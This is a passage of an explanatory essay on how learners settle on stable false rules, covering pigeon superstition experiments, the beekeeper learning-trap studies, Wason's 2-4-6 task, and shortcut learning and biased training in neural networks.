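They also tested a version of their method on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model's average error was still low and shrank roughly as 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the conclusion beyond the fully observed environments of the original proof.

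The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, shows that under its assumptions a controller's action must be a fixed function of the system's state. Richens and colleagues point out that this is much weaker than the theorem's reputed conclusion, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. The function could prescribe the same action in every state, so a heater that is always on would count as a model of the room.

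The theorem about goals doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. It also requires the agent to have less causal knowledge than the theorem about changes does. If the pressure and the needle always move together and none of the agent's actions can separate them, the agent can predict the effects of everything it does without knowing which moves the other. It would find out what it was missing only if something outside its control, such as the child, moved the needle.

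The same method can also recover false models. If an agent chooses well by the standards of its own beliefs, its choices reveal those beliefs, whether or not they are true. In the theorem, the recovered model is accurate because the agent actually achieves its goals.

### Which demands expose a false rule

These theorems are consistent with one another because they require different things of the learner. An error that goes unnoticed under one goal can show up under a second. The learner who stayed in a Berk–Nash equilibrium at x = 1 never found out that her average result was 1 + 2x rather than the 2 + x she believed it to be. If someone asked her for a result of 5, she would choose x = 3 and get 7 on average.

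More tasks of the same kind may not expose a false belief, though. The misinformed manager could compete in many markets and profit from a false belief in each. But if someone asked her how far total output must fall to raise the profit per unit from 3 to 5, she would answer 4 units, when 2 would be enough.

The theorems by Richens and his co-authors describe what a broadly competent agent must have learned. They don't show that evolution, a market or a training procedure will produce broad competence, and a learner that faces few demands may never need it. Berke and colleagues think humans have so many goals that they must see the world largely as it is, but accept that the interface theory may be right about a dung beetle, which perhaps has only one use for its ball of dung.

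## Laboratory experiments on pigeons and people

A proof shows what a learner will do if the learner meets the proof's assumptions, but real animals and people may not meet them. In a laboratory, an experimenter sets the true rule and can compare it with what the learner does.

### Rituals in the pigeon cage

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist Skinner described how hungry pigeons behaved when food came regardless of what they did. He put each bird in a cage for a few minutes a day, where a clock-controlled hopper offered food for five seconds at a time, typically every 15 seconds. Six of the eight birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when they counted them. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an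 invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made brushing movements towards the floor.

Skinner attributed the rituals to accidental reinforcement. If a bird happens to be turning when food arrives, the food makes it more likely to turn again. It is then more likely to be turning at the next delivery, which strengthens the habit further. He compared the birds to gamblers with rituals for changing their luck at cards.

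The rituals could last a long time. One bird began hopping from side to side while it received food once a minute. When Skinner stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly gave up. It started again when the food resumed. After Skinner stopped and restarted the food a second time, the bird walked about the cage instead and never went back to hopping.

If Skinner's account is right, these habits are stable over time but may differ if the experiment is repeated, because each bird's ritual depends on what it was doing when the food first came. A bird that turned constantly would also have evidence that seemed to support turning, much like a person with a self-confirming belief. But it could have discovered its mistake without losing any food, since food would have come just as often if it had stood still.

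### What the birds did second by second

Skinner's report was short, and Steele (2019) points out in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)* that it omits the number of sessions and how close in time each response was to the food. Skinner's explanation depends on that second detail, because food can accidentally strengthen only what a bird is doing when the food arrives or just before.

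Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, supplied the missing records. They used six pigeons and three schedules:

- food every 12 seconds, whatever the bird did;
- food at irregular intervals of 3 to 21 seconds, whatever the bird did;
- food for the first peck at a lit key at least 12 seconds after the last feeding.

Four birds had both free-food schedules, and two of them then moved to the third schedule. Two other birds had only the third. Simmelhag watched the birds and pressed a button for each of 16 kinds of behaviour, so the researchers could work out how likely each kind was in every second after a feeding.

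The behaviour fell into two classes. Soon after eating, the birds turned, flapped their wings, pecked the floor or moved along the wall. These interim activities varied from bird to bird and rarely coincided with food. Later in the interval each bird began a terminal response, which usually continued until food arrived. All four birds on free food ended up with the same terminal response, pecking at the wall that held the feeder.

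Staddon and Simmelhag suspected that some of Skinner's rituals were interim activities, which are sometimes much more striking than the terminal response. If so, food could hardly have strengthened them, because they had usually stopped before the food came.

The terminal response was a problem for Skinner too. Bird 49, which had never been in an experiment, did almost nothing in its first seven sessions except keep its head in the food opening. As Steele reads the records, it spent more than 90 per cent of the last two seconds before food in this position. With 64 feedings a session, food must have arrived about 400 times while its head was there. By Skinner's account, the habit should have become extremely strong. In the eighth session the bird abruptly dropped it and pecked the wall instead, which it had not done in any earlier session. Accidental reinforcement can't explain this, because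 food had never coincided with a peck.

Three of the four birds began with their heads in the food opening and later switched to pecking. The birds started pecking anywhere from the first session of free food to the thirty-eighth, and none gave it up once it had started. One bird kept pecking for 140 sessions.

This stable behaviour depended on when food was likely. When food came every 12 seconds, the birds started their terminal response six to eight seconds after eating. On the irregular schedule, where food could come after three seconds, they started after about two. No interval on that schedule lasted between 13 and 21 seconds, and during this gap two birds became slightly less likely to make their terminal response. One of them briefly went back to turning.

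It is much less clear that the birds had learned anything, true or false, about what caused the food. Their pattern of behavior hardly changed when they actually had to peck to get food. Staddon and Simmelhag also cite a 1969 experiment by David and Harriet Williams, in which a key lit up for a few seconds before each feeding. Pigeons pecked the key even when a peck turned off the light and cancelled the food. A bird that pecked because it had learned that pecking brings food should have stopped.

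Staddon and Simmelhag thought that in most cases the birds were responding to the expected food much as they would to food, since pigeons peck what they eat. In 1985 Timberlake and Lucas, in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, found that this could not be the whole explanation. Their birds, fed every 15 seconds, hardly pecked the wall. They stepped from side to side along it, bumped it with their breasts, and bobbed and swung their heads. The first four birds behaved almost identically within two sessions, which is hard to explain if each bird's habit came from whatever it happened to be doing when food arrived.

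Other experiments by Timberlake and Lucas tested Skinner's account more directly. They trained two birds to peck and two to turn by rewarding them with food, then switched to free food. On Skinner's account, the birds should have kept pecking or turning, because they were already doing so when the free food started. Instead, the trained behaviour declined rapidly, and all four took up the usual movements along the wall. Another four birds received no food for 12 sessions, until they stood nearly motionless. When food resumed, they returned to their old pattern, unlike Skinner's hopping bird.

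Consequences still had some effect. When Timberlake and Lucas withheld food from birds that stayed near the hopper, all four still developed the movements along the wall, but three later made them less. The researchers concluded that frequent food sets off parts of the pigeon's natural feeding behaviour, which depend on the surroundings. When they put the hopper in the middle of the floor of a large chamber, the birds circled it as if foraging on the ground.

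Pigeons can therefore share a stable habit because they belong to the same species, even if none of them has learned that the habit works. Their rituals are weak evidence that they have learned false rules, because an observer can't easily tell what rule, if any, they are following. Experiments on people can address this problem by offering choices where different rules lead to different answers.

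### A trap made of bees

Suppose one meal in five at a restaurant is bad, and every diner stops going after her first bad meal. Within ten visits, about 89 per cent will have stopped going, and they will never learn that most of the meals are good. Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too.

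The diners' error starts with bad luck, but Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, showed that people can fall into a similar trap when chance plays no part. In their task, a person plays a beekeeper who meets cartoon bees one at a time and chooses whether to approach each one for honey or avoid it. The bees differ in features such as their legs, wings and body pattern, and a combination of two features marks the dangerous ones. For one player, bees that are both spotted and six-legged might be dangerous and all others friendly. The player finds out whether a bee was dangerous only if she approaches it.

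In the version that most later experiments used, a friendly bee earns 1 point and a dangerous one costs 3. A quarter of the bees are dangerous, so 16 trials bring the following:

| What the player does | Friendly bees approached | Dangerous bees approached | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids only six-legged spotted bees (the true rule) | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Avoids all spotted bees (a one-feature rule) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
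| Approaches every bee | 12 | 4 | 0 |

A player who avoids all spotted bees never loses points, because every bee she approaches earns the point she expects. She gets no feedback on the ones she avoids. Her rule makes sense if she ignores legs, since half of the spotted bees earn her 1 point and half lose her 3, an average loss of 1 point. To improve on it, she would have to notice that spotted bees with two legs are always friendly.

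Many people fall into this trap. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, found that it survived several changes to the task meant to prevent it. In those experiments, as Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024) report in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?*, only about 20 per cent of people learned the true rule and about 45 per cent settled on a one-feature rule. The rest followed neither closely enough to count. (Researchers usually credit someone with a rule if at least 15 of 16 choices fit it.)

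### Missing feedback and narrow attention

People might use one feature simply because two are hard to learn. To test this, researchers tell a comparison group what every bee was, including the bees its members avoided. Rich and Gureckis found that people with this full feedback chose correctly on 81.5 per cent of test trials, compared with 71.5 per cent for people who got feedback only on bees they approached.

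Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention*, found a clearer difference in the rules people used. With full feedback, 72 per cent ended with the true rule and 5.3 per cent with a one-feature rule. Without feedback on the bees they avoided, 48 per cent ended with the true rule and 21.3 per cent with a one-feature rule. Most people can therefore learn the true rule with full feedback, and many still learn it without.

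Computer simulations suggest that missing feedback is only part of the cause. Rich and Gureckis used a model of how people categorise things, in which learners shift attention towards features that have helped them predict results. Simulated learners who got feedback only on the bees they approached went on avoiding some friendly ones. The trap disappeared if they got feedback on every bee, or if their attention could not shift. It also disappeared if they got feedback just as often but on randomly chosen bees, so the problem was which bees they learned about rather than how many.

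Liu and colleagues tested the role of attention in people by changing the order of the first 24 bees. In terms of the example, one group saw only striped bees and six-legged spotted bees for the first 18 trials, before meeting a friendly spotted bee. Until then, avoiding all spotted bees had worked perfectly. In this group, 42.7 per cent ended with a one-feature rule, twice the percentage when the order was random. When people saw the bees in the same order but got full feedback, only 8 per cent ended with a one-feature rule.

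The researchers then fitted a version of the attention model to each person's choices, and estimated that people who had seen the bees in this order skewed their attention more heavily toward one of the two relevant features. These estimates come from the same choices they are meant to explain, so they are not independent evidence about attention. Recording where people look is a more direct measure. *The role of attentional processes in the emergence and prevention* describes two experiments that used an eye tracker to do this, and many people in them again fell into the trap.

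But broad attention doesn't guarantee success. Some people in Liu and colleagues' experiment followed neither a one-feature rule nor the true rule, yet their estimated attention was spread about as evenly as it was for people who knew the true rule. They often failed to learn which combinations of features were dangerous. When people got no feedback on the bees they avoided, this group averaged about 85 points, compared with 98 for those using a one-feature rule and 123 for those using the true rule. Someone who gave up a one-feature rule without finding the true one could easily do worse.

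### Remedies that failed and one that worked

People rarely escape the trap through more experience of the same kind. In *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*, Hayes, Young and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which fewer than 5 per cent of people who fell into the trap early escaped during extensive further play. They add that trapped people often fail to notice when the rewards change.

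In Rich and Gureckis's simulations of the attention model, learners did better in the long run if each bee had its own distinctive markings or if some features were hidden at random, since both changes discourage learners from concentrating on one feature. Hayes and colleagues reported that with people, these changes and a third, which made the results partly random, either left the trap as common as before or stopped people from learning any useful rule.

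Liu and colleagues showed people every kind of friendly bee before the first dangerous one. This did not reliably help either. 28.9 per cent still ended with a one-feature rule, and about the same share found the true rule as with a random order. Another version with more dangerous bees early on worked no better.

Reversing the payoffs did help. *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021) describes an experiment in which, in one condition, people gained 3 points for bees with the special pair of features and lost 1 point for all others. In the final test, the odds that they used the true rule rather than a one-feature rule were eight times as high as with the usual payoffs. The advantage remained in a second experiment, in which people were told how common good and bad bees were.

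Li and colleagues think that frequent losses made people pay more attention and explore more. But the reversed payoffs also change the feedback people get. If six-legged spotted bees are now the only good ones, a player who approaches all spotted bees loses a point on half of them, so she keeps getting evidence that her rule is wrong. Under the usual payoffs, a player with a one-feature rule makes mistakes only by avoiding good bees. The improvement may therefore come from the change in feedback as much as from any effect of losses on attention.

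A trapped player could also risk approaching the bees she has been avoiding. Suppose the usual payoffs apply and 64 trials remain, 16 of them with two-legged spotted bees. If these bees are friendly, approaching them all will earn her 16 points. If the first one stings her, she loses 3 points and can go back to avoiding them. The risk is worth taking if she thinks there is more than about a 16 per cent chance that they are friendly. So most trapped people either think the chance is lower than that or haven't considered that the bees might be friendly.

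### Watching another player

Another player's choices can suggest the possibility. Hayes and colleagues had 174 adults play 64 trials of the bee task. By the end, 34.5 per cent used the true rule, 32.2 per cent were in the trap and the rest used neither rule. Everyone then watched 32 choices by another player, without seeing the results, and played another 64 trials. The other player was a computer program, though the researchers told people that its choices matched those of real participants.

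Of the trapped people who watched someone use the same rule as they did, 93.3 per cent still used a one-feature rule at the end. Of those who watched someone use the true rule, nearly 40 per cent adopted it. People who already knew the true rule kept it whatever they saw. They had approached the disputed bees themselves and knew the payoff for doing so.

A second experiment showed that trapped people can benefit from watching a player with a different false rule. If one person avoids all spotted bees and another avoids all six-legged ones, the second approaches two-legged spotted bees, which the first has been missing. About 30 per cent of trapped people who watched such a player found the true rule. They could not have learned it by copying, so what they saw must have led them to explore.

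These percentages come from small groups, since each experiment had only about 50 trapped people split between two conditions. The experiments also had no group that kept playing without watching anyone, so they can't rule out that seeing another person use the same rule discouraged some people from exploring. Hayes and colleagues consider this unlikely because so few people escaped in earlier experiments that had no observation phase.

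People can also pick up a false rule by watching others. Among people who had not settled on either kind of rule in the first experiment, 48 per cent of those who watched a one-feature player adopted that player's rule, and 49 per cent of those who watched someone use the true rule adopted it.

Budiono and colleagues did include people who kept playing alone. In two experiments, none of the 19 trapped people in each of these control groups found the true rule. Among trapped people who could see the choices of a partner using the true rule, a third learned it, which is close to the result of Hayes and colleagues. The results differed more when the partner used the other one-feature rule, with fewer than 10 per cent of people escaping.

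The tasks differed in ways that could explain this. In the experiments by Budiono and colleagues, people saw each of their partner's choices just after making their own, and the bees had four features instead of three, so the partner's rule was probably harder to work out. A sting also took away 5 points instead of 3. By the earlier calculation, a trapped player would then have to see about a 24 per cent chance that the avoided bees were friendly before trying one.

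Budiono and colleagues tested the first explanation by telling people their partner's rule in words. This time, 80 per cent of trapped people whose partner used the true rule learned it, as did more than 30 per cent of those whose partner used the other one-feature rule. But over 15 per cent of the second group copied their partner's rule and so moved from one trap to another. They could have rejected this rule from their own experience, because they had already earned points from bees they would have avoided under it.

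The same three researchers followed this up with five experiments. Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025), in *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, found that most trapped people stayed trapped even after watching a partner use the best rule. In *How does social learning affect trapped learners?*, also from 2025, Budiono and colleagues attribute this to difficulty working out the partner's rule, rather than a lack of trust. People who correctly inferred that their partner was using the true rule almost always adopted it.

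### Why children fall in less often

Children escape this kind of trap more easily than adults. Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, used a version of the task with 16 blocks and a machine. Blocks called "zaffs" earned children a sticker or adults a star, and other blocks took two away. The blocks were black or white and spotted or striped, and only one combination, such as white and striped, led to a loss.

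In the most direct comparison, four- and five-year-olds tried 89 per cent of the zaffs they met, while adults tried 70 per cent. When asked afterwards which blocks were zaffs, the young children had about ten times the adults' odds of using the true rule rather than a one-feature rule. Six- and seven-year-olds fell in between.

Liquin and Gopnik tested whether children explored more because they expected better results. They asked everyone to guess the type of each of the first four blocks, after choosing whether to try it but before seeing what it did. Children's and adults' guesses did not differ reliably, but children were more willing to try a block that they expected to give a bad result. The researchers estimated that four- and five-year-olds did so about 76 per cent of the time, six- and seven-year-olds 29 per cent and adults 6 per cent.

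This exploration reduced the children's final totals. Everyone started with four stickers or stars, and anyone who tried all 16 blocks would have finished with eight. The youngest children averaged 8.75, only slightly more, while adults averaged 11.16. In a longer game the children could have made more use of what they had learned, but some of them kept trying blocks that had already lost them stickers or stars.

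It is also uncertain how general the children's knowledge was. When Liquin and Gopnik showed them similar blocks in a new colour, the children were no longer reliably more accurate than adults. They may have remembered what the four familiar kinds did without forming a rule they could apply to new blocks.

In another experiment, adults who saw the sort of evidence that children usually collect learned like children, and children who saw the sort that adults usually collect learned like adults. This supports the view that children and adults learn differently mainly because they choose to try different things. But Hayes and colleagues point out that the participants also got explicit hints about the rule, so the experiment doesn't show that the evidence alone would have been enough.

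### When testing what one expects goes wrong

The adults with the bees and blocks had a reason not to explore, because they lost something when they guessed wrong. People can settle on a false rule even when they lose nothing by testing it. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule he had in mind. They could propose as many triples as they liked, and he told them whether each fitted. He asked them to announce the rule once they were highly confident of it.

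Many people first think of a rule such as "numbers that go up by two". A student with this idea might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear each time that the numbers fit. But Wason's rule was "numbers in increasing order". Every triple that goes up by two also increases, so she can't discover that her rule is too narrow by trying triples that fit it. She needs to try one that she expects to fail, such as 1, 2, 3. Only six of the 29 students announced the correct rule without first announcing a wrong one.

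Wason took this as evidence that people look for confirmation and don't test their ideas. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha replied in 1987, in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, that testing cases one expects to fit a rule is different from trying to protect a belief. Such a positive test can refute a rule if the rule covers some cases it shouldn't. Positive tests were useless in Wason's task because every case that fits the rule people most easily think of also fits the true rule.

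They argued that positive tests are often the better choice, especially when the property is rare. Suppose a forest has 100 kinds of mushroom, 10 of them poisonous. A forager's rule also picks out 10 kinds as poisonous, but only eight of them are, so it includes two harmless kinds and misses two poisonous ones. If she sends a laboratory one of the 10 kinds her rule picks out, the result has a 20 per cent chance of proving her wrong. If she sends one of the other 90, the chance is only about 2 per cent. When a rule picks out as many cases as really have the property, a positive test is more likely than a negative one to reveal an error if fewer than half of all cases have the property.

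The usual bee task is more like Wason's. Three quarters of the bees are friendly, and a player who thinks that only striped bees are friendly has a rule that covers only friendly bees but misses some of them. When she approaches only the bees she expects to be friendly, she is running positive tests that can't fail. When Li and colleagues reversed the payoffs, good bees became rare and a one-feature rule covered too many bees, so a player with the same habit would soon discover her mistake.

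## Controlled experiments on trained neural networks

Learned rules are easier to study in neural networks than in animals. An experimenter watching a pigeon can only guess what rule it is following, but with a network she can plant a false regularity in the training data and then test the trained network on thousands of cases where the regularity no longer holds. She can also copy the network and train the copies on different data, or train it again from another random start.

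### Planted shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a rule a shortcut if it works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. Animals can also learn from unintended cues. The paper describes rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, which they see poorly, but were actually smelling the paint. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell stars from moons, using pictures with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network used position to tell the shapes apart, and when their positions changed, it did no better than guessing.

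Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels would all have worked on the original pictures, so testing a network on new pictures with the same arrangement can't show which rule it is using. Which rule it learns depends partly on its design. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have relied on position.

In *What do AI algorithms actually learn?* (2019), Thesing, Antun and Hansen had earlier used the term "false structure" for a rule that agrees with the true one on all the training data but differs from it elsewhere. In one experiment, a network had to sort numbers into two classes that alternated across seven intervals. A second input revealed the class, since it was 0 for one and 0.0001 for the other. With this cue, the network learned the false rule from seven examples and still used it after 5,000. Without the cue,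 5,000 examples were too few to learn the true rule, but 10,000 were enough.

In another experiment, a network learned from 60 images to tell horizontal stripes from vertical ones. The two kinds of image also differed in brightness, but too slightly for a person to see. When the researchers swapped the brightness levels, accuracy fell from 100 per cent to zero. The network seemed to be adding up the brightness of all the pixels, but its results with smaller differences in brightness didn't quite fit that rule. So even researchers who plant a cue themselves may not know exactly what rule a network has learned from it.

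LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a theorem that helps explain why networks learn shortcuts instead of the true rule. In their model, the right answer depends on whether two features differ, and neither feature predicts it alone. A third feature matches the answer in almost every training case, and the network learns this feature first. If exceptions are rare enough, the network gets nearly all the ordinary cases right and nearly all the exceptions wrong, even with about as much data as it would have needed to learn the true rule had the shortcut been absent.

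This happens because each case changes the network in proportion to the probability the network gives the wrong answer. Once the shortcut lets it give 99 per cent to the right answer in ordinary cases, each of them has only a fiftieth of the effect it had when the network was undecided, so they do little more to teach it the true rule. Each exception still has a large effect, so their frequency matters. If one case in ten is an exception, the exceptions together have about 11 times the effect of all the ordinary cases. LaBonte and Muthukumar give preliminary evidence that when exceptions stay this common, the network eventually learns the true rule, although it doesn't forget the shortcut.

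Repairing one part of the network may not remove a shortcut either. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on skewed and clean data and finds that the whole network contributes. Early layers mostly pick up the shortcut, while later layers mostly lose the features the task is about.

### True labels, false labels and a steady bias

In the chest X-ray experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the shortcut was the projection. A network that used only the projection would have been wrong on almost all of the images where the usual link between projection and disease didn't hold. Their network was right on about 40 per cent of those images, so it had probably learned something about hearts too, but gave the projection more weight. The figure is rough because it comes from only 53 images. Zhang and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration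 and don't claim that disease and projection are perfectly linked in the full collection.

More systematic tests used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network first trained on clean images, then on a version in which every picture of a car had a slightly brighter square, four pixels wide, in the corner. All the labels were still correct. After 20 more passes through the data, accuracy on cars without the square had dropped from about 90 per cent to 62 per cent.

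False labels did less harm when they were random than when they depended on the network's own predictions. With about half of the cars mislabelled at random, accuracy on cars stayed above 90 per cent, presumably because "car" was still the most common label for a car. When the false labels depended on the network's predictions, a correct prediction for a car could lead to a wrong label, and a wrong prediction could become the label. Average accuracy on cars in these runs ended between 23 and 50 per cent, with large differences between runs.

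Zhang and colleagues' proof shows the effect of a consistent error in its simplest form. Suppose a learner adjusts a number θ in small steps to reduce an error L(θ), but every adjustment includes a bias b:

new θ = θ − η × (L′(θ) + b)

Here η is the step size and L′ is the slope of L. The bias b makes learning settle where the slope is −b instead of where it is zero. For the man whose scale reads two kilograms too high, let L(θ) = (θ − 70)²/2, where 70 is his true weight, and let b = −2. His estimate then settles at 72. If η is 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance to 72, so the estimate converges as smoothly as it would to 70 without the bias.

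A language model behaved in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, on school mathematics problems, first with correct solutions. Then, for problems that mentioned percentages, ratios or fractions, they kept the original working but added a step that multiplied the answer by 1.25. They left the other solutions correct.

Training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, fell from 0.237 to 0.007. Accuracy on new problems of the affected kind fell from 67 per cent to about 6 per cent, while accuracy on other problems fell only from 77 to about 70 per cent. Five runs with different random starts all ended at similar levels, so the error was also stable across repetitions. The model had learned its training answers well, but the loss could not show that those answers were wrong because it compared the model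 only with them.

In another version, the model's own answers influenced its later training. Every 500 steps, the researchers had it answer the affected training problems. For some of these problems, they then set the training solution to whichever solution, true or false, was closer to the model's answer. A model that had begun to make the error could therefore receive more examples of it, as with the seller whose prices produced data that agreed with her belief. Accuracy on affected problems fell to 13 per cent after 1,700 steps. But fixed false answers had already lowered it to 11 per cent after 1,000 steps, so the experiment doesn't show that the feedback reduced accuracy further.

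### A search that overlooked the best region

Zhang and colleagues also simulated a search for new materials in which the learner chose its own experiments. The learner was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates values at untried points from results at nearby ones, rather than a neural network. Each candidate material was a point in a five-dimensional space. Region A of this space was broad and fairly good, with an average value of about 0.67. Region B was better, at 0.73, but narrow and remote.

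The learner started with 32 observations and chose 300 more, each time looking for points likely to improve on its best result so far. In 19 of 20 runs, it ended up ranking A above B without having found anywhere better than A. In a related run of the same kind of system, the average prediction error across the whole space fell early and stayed low. A small region hardly affects this average, even if it contains the best material, so the learner's predictions could still look good.

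Zhang and colleagues gave each of the 19 learners up to ten new observations at random points, and no learner changed its ranking. One observation near B corrected 13 of the learners, and five corrected all 19. Random points rarely land in a small region when there are several dimensions. For example, a region that covers a fifth of the range in each of five dimensions takes up 1/3,125 of the space, so ten random points have about a 0.3 per cent chance of hitting it.

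The researchers then paired each run with a twin world in which A really was better than B. The learner had the same 332 observations in both worlds, so it believed in both that A was better, but this was true only in the twin. The belief fails Nozick's first condition, because the learner would have believed that A was better even if it had not been. The comparison assumes that the same search could have produced the same results in both worlds, which is plausible if the worlds differ only where the learner had not looked.

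The experiment's design guaranteed that identical data would produce identical beliefs, so this is not an empirical finding. The corrections are more informative because they made the ranking depend on which region was better. After five observations near B, every learner in the original world came to prefer B, while every learner in the twin still preferred A.

Targeted evidence also helped the network that had learned to associate the bright square with cars. Adding the square to pictures of other things changed 33.5 per cent of its predictions, compared with 1.2 per cent for a network trained on clean images. Zhang and colleagues retrained it on 50 targeted examples while replaying ordinary training images. About half the examples were correctly labelled pictures of other things with the square, and the rest were cars without it. The share of changed predictions fell to about 10 per cent,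 and accuracy on cars rose from 48 to 81 per cent. Retraining on the same pictures without any squares reduced the share by only 9 percentage points, compared with 23 when the squares were included.

In both experiments, the researchers had planted the error or knew where it was, so they could choose evidence that exposed it. They selected the 19 searches because the learner had overlooked everything better than A, so finding a false ranking in all 19 does not show how often such errors occur. They say they have no general method for finding unknown errors.

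### When a constant changes the task

Zhang and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots are harder to interpret. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns which actions bring the most reward. They trained a one-legged robot called Hopper for a million steps, then continued training with 1 subtracted from its reward at every step. Its total reward under the original scoring fell by 30 to 42 per cent, depending on how long the altered training lasted.

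They treat the subtraction as a fixed bias that doesn't depend on what the robot does. But the total subtracted does depend on the robot's behaviour, because an episode ends when the robot falls. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, which documents the simulation, lists three parts of the reward: a default bonus of 1 for each step that the robot stays upright, a reward for moving forwards, and a small penalty for effort. Subtracting 1 therefore cancels the bonus. A robot that falls still loses any future reward for moving forwards, but it loses less than before.

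This can change which behaviour is best. Training valued each step's reward at 99 per cent of the previous step's. Suppose a steady gait earns 2 per step for moving forwards and never ends in a fall, while a faster gait earns 3.5 but ends in a fall after 100 steps. Their values at the start of an episode are:

| Reward | Steady gait | Faster gait |
|---|---|---|
| Original, including the bonus | 300 | 285 |
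| After subtracting 1 per step | 200 | 222 |

A robot that learned perfectly would switch to the faster gait. It would then score only 450 per episode by the original standard, compared with 3,000 for the steady gait over the full 1,000 steps.

De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) explain in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* that if one subtracts a large enough constant from every reward, the best policy is to end the episode as quickly as possible. To correct this, they subtract b/(1 − γ) instead of b on the step that ends the episode, where b is the shift and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. For Hopper, b/(1 − γ) is 100, so every gait loses exactly 100 in total. The steady gait is then worth 200 and the faster one 185, which restores their original order. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025)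 likewise warns that shifting all rewards by the same amount changes the underlying problem when a task has episodes.

Hopper's decline may mean that the robot learned a different task well, but the robot may also have learned badly. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, found that standard methods perform much worse after a constant shift in reward even in tasks that never end, where the shift doesn't change the best policy. Zhang and colleagues measured total reward, which doesn't distinguish these explanations. Repeating the experiment with the correction would help, because a decline caused only by the changed task should then disappear.

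In other runs, they left the reward alone but randomly reversed the signal that indicates to the network whether an action went better or worse than expected. If the probability of reversal is p, the average signal is 1 − 2p times its normal strength. At p = 0.3, the average signal still has the right sign, and the effect on performance was small or inconsistent. At 0.5, the average is zero, and performance fell in both robots they tested. At 0.7, the average has the wrong sign, and after a million steps both robots had lost 98 per cent of their original reward.

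Training did not break down numerically in any of these runs. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish convergence, so the runs show that behaviour got worse during apparently normal training, not that it had settled on a false rule.

### Two grammars from the same questions

Grammar is a cleaner example of how networks settle on a rule. To turn "The birds that can sing will fly" into a question, an English speaker moves "will", the auxiliary in the main verb phrase, to the front. This is a tree rule, because it depends on how the phrases fit together. A simpler word-order rule would move the first auxiliary and produce "Can the birds that sing will fly?" For a sentence like "The birds will fly", the two rules give the same question.

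In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis trained small language models on questions that all fitted both rules, then tested them on sentences where the rules differ. The models also had to copy statements, and the researchers varied which kinds of statement the models saw. Some had a clause in the middle, such as "The birds that can sing will fly", and others had one at the end, such as "The birds will see the dogs that can swim".

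When the statements never had a clause in the middle, none of the 50 models, each trained from a different random start, learned the tree rule. When the statements always had one, the models strongly favoured the tree rule. All the models formed ordinary questions perfectly. With mixed statements, the outcome could depend on the random start. For example, when a tenth of the statements had the clause at the end, some models settled on the tree rule and others on the word-order rule. Every model that was stable on the test sentences got either all of them right or all of them wrong.

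Even the models that learned the correct rule, the tree rule, would have learned it if English formed questions by the word-order rule instead, because they would have seen the same training questions and statements. They were right because their training statements and their bias happened to favour the rule that English uses.

Other models never settled. Their accuracy on the test sentences swung up and down throughout training, although their training loss and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed steady. Qin and colleagues found that the variety of sentence structures in the statements also affected whether models settled. With fewer than five structures, models were stable but had only memorised what to do with familiar structures. With between five and 20, they were often unstable. With 50 or more, they reliably settled on a general rule, and the mix of statements determined which one.

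A model that seems to have settled may also change later. Qin and colleagues describe 2023 work by Shikhar Murty and co-authors in which models switched from the word-order rule to the tree rule long after their accuracy on ordinary questions had stopped improving.

Later studies show that the network's design also affects the result. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when 90 per cent of the statements favoured the tree rule, most six-layer networks got every test sentence right and a few got every one wrong. Three-layer networks clustered around 70 per cent, so they applied neither rule consistently. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) added a stack, a form of memory in which the last item stored is the first one retrieved. Stacks suit nested phrases, and some networks with them came to prefer the tree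 rule after training on ambiguous questions. In one case they produced the entire question correctly 32 per cent of the time, whereas earlier networks had typically scored zero.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 networks to judge strings of brackets. The training data fitted two rules, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other also requiring the brackets to be properly nested. All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on ordinary strings, but on strings that satisfy only the first rule, such as "())(()", most fell into separate groups that followed one rule or the other.

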